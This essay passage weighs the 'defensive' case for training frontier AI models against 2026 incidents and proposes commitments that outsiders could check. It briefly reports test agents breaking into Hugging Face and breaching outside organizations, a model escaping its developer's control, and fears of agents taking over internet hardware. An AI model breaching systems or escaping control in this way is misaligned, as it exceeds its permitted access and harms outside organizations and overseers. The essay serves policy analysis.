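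In 2026 some of the threat came from the developers themselves, though people who make the defensive argument usually say it will come from others. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three outside organizations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). According to Sanders's letter, Meta also reported a model escaping its control.

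The Hugging Face incident did little damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet's hardware and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He asks every frontier company to act as though the incident had happened to it.

These incidents support the premise that AI can carry out serious attacks, but they weaken the premise that the threat will come whatever this developer does. A developer can prevent its own model from attacking anyone by not training it, or by testing it more safely. Suppose we expect ten serious AI attacks next year, seven by criminals and states and three by developers' own agents. If a faster schedule lets defenders stop two of the seven but leads to two more accidental attacks by developers' agents, the total is still ten, although an advocate of speed who counts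 only attacks by criminals and states would report a fall from seven to five.

Business Today reports that in November Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. They said unreleased models were far more capable than public ones and that researchers had no reliable way to control them in internal tests. Some employees thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Some also feared that executives would put commercial interests first. The sources were anonymous, so we can't tell how common each view is.

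TRT Haber also reports that people inside the companies and in the wider research community had discussed using the most advanced models only internally. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't automatically make it safe. Several of the year's incidents support this, because they involved models under test that the public couldn't use. A developer's staff may also give an internal model access to valuable code and computers, and thieves may try to copy the model.

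Keeping a model only for internal use also weakens the defensive argument for training it. A water utility can't use a model that the developer never shares, though it could still benefit if the developer used the model to find flaws and sent out the fixes.

### Commitments that outsiders could check

A promise to "help defenders" is almost impossible to break. A developer that wants people to believe its defensive claim could make promises like these, in which the numbers are only examples:

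| Commitment | Checkable example |
|---|---|
| A named threat | Criminals entering water utilities' networks through known software flaws |
| A reserved share of computing power | 5 percent each quarter for outside defenders to find, repair and test flaws |
| Published repair figures | Flaws reported, patched and installed, by severity, every quarter |
| A stopping condition | No larger training run while fewer than half of the flaws reported over 90 days ago have a patch |
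| An outside auditor | Independent evaluators who check the records and publish without the company's approval |

A developer that names the threat cannot justify a model as a defense against one danger and then measure its success against another. If the threat is criminals breaking into water utilities, a better score at designing proteins is not evidence of progress.

A reserved share of computing power needs a precise definition. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a minimum share for alignment and safety work. thezvi likes the idea but warns that what should count is hard to define. A developer could label ordinary coding research "defensive" and meet its quota without changing anything. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on controlling superintelligence, but Fortune reported in 2024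 that the team never received anything close to this. OpenAI had published the percentage but had no outside auditor to check it.

Developers that report repair figures should track each flaw until users have installed the fix. The EU's cybersecurity agency and its partner CERT-EU reported that maintainers confirmed 95 percent of 88 possible issues as genuine, which is useful evidence that the AI's findings were accurate. A developer should then report how many of those issues have been fixed.

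The threshold in the stopping condition is one half because, in the earlier model of flaw-finding, better discovery on both sides helps attackers whenever defenders repair less than half. Anthropic would probably have failed the condition in the autumn, when most of the open-source flaws it had reported by May still had no known patch. A developer could cheat by reporting fewer flaws or only easy ones, so it would also have to promise a minimum amount of scanning. A developer that wanted to resume sooner could pay for more maintainers, so the condition would give it a commercial reason to fund repairs.

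Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Under Amodei's September plan, these evaluators could see internal risk assessments and publish their findings, with limited restrictions for confidentiality and security. On December 2, thezvi wrote that evaluators are not getting the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts audits will matter unless a bad result has consequences. Under Amodei's proposed law, a regulator could block a dangerous model's release, but a voluntary auditor can only publish its findings. The auditor's contract should therefore at least prevent the company from delaying publication until the next training run has begun.
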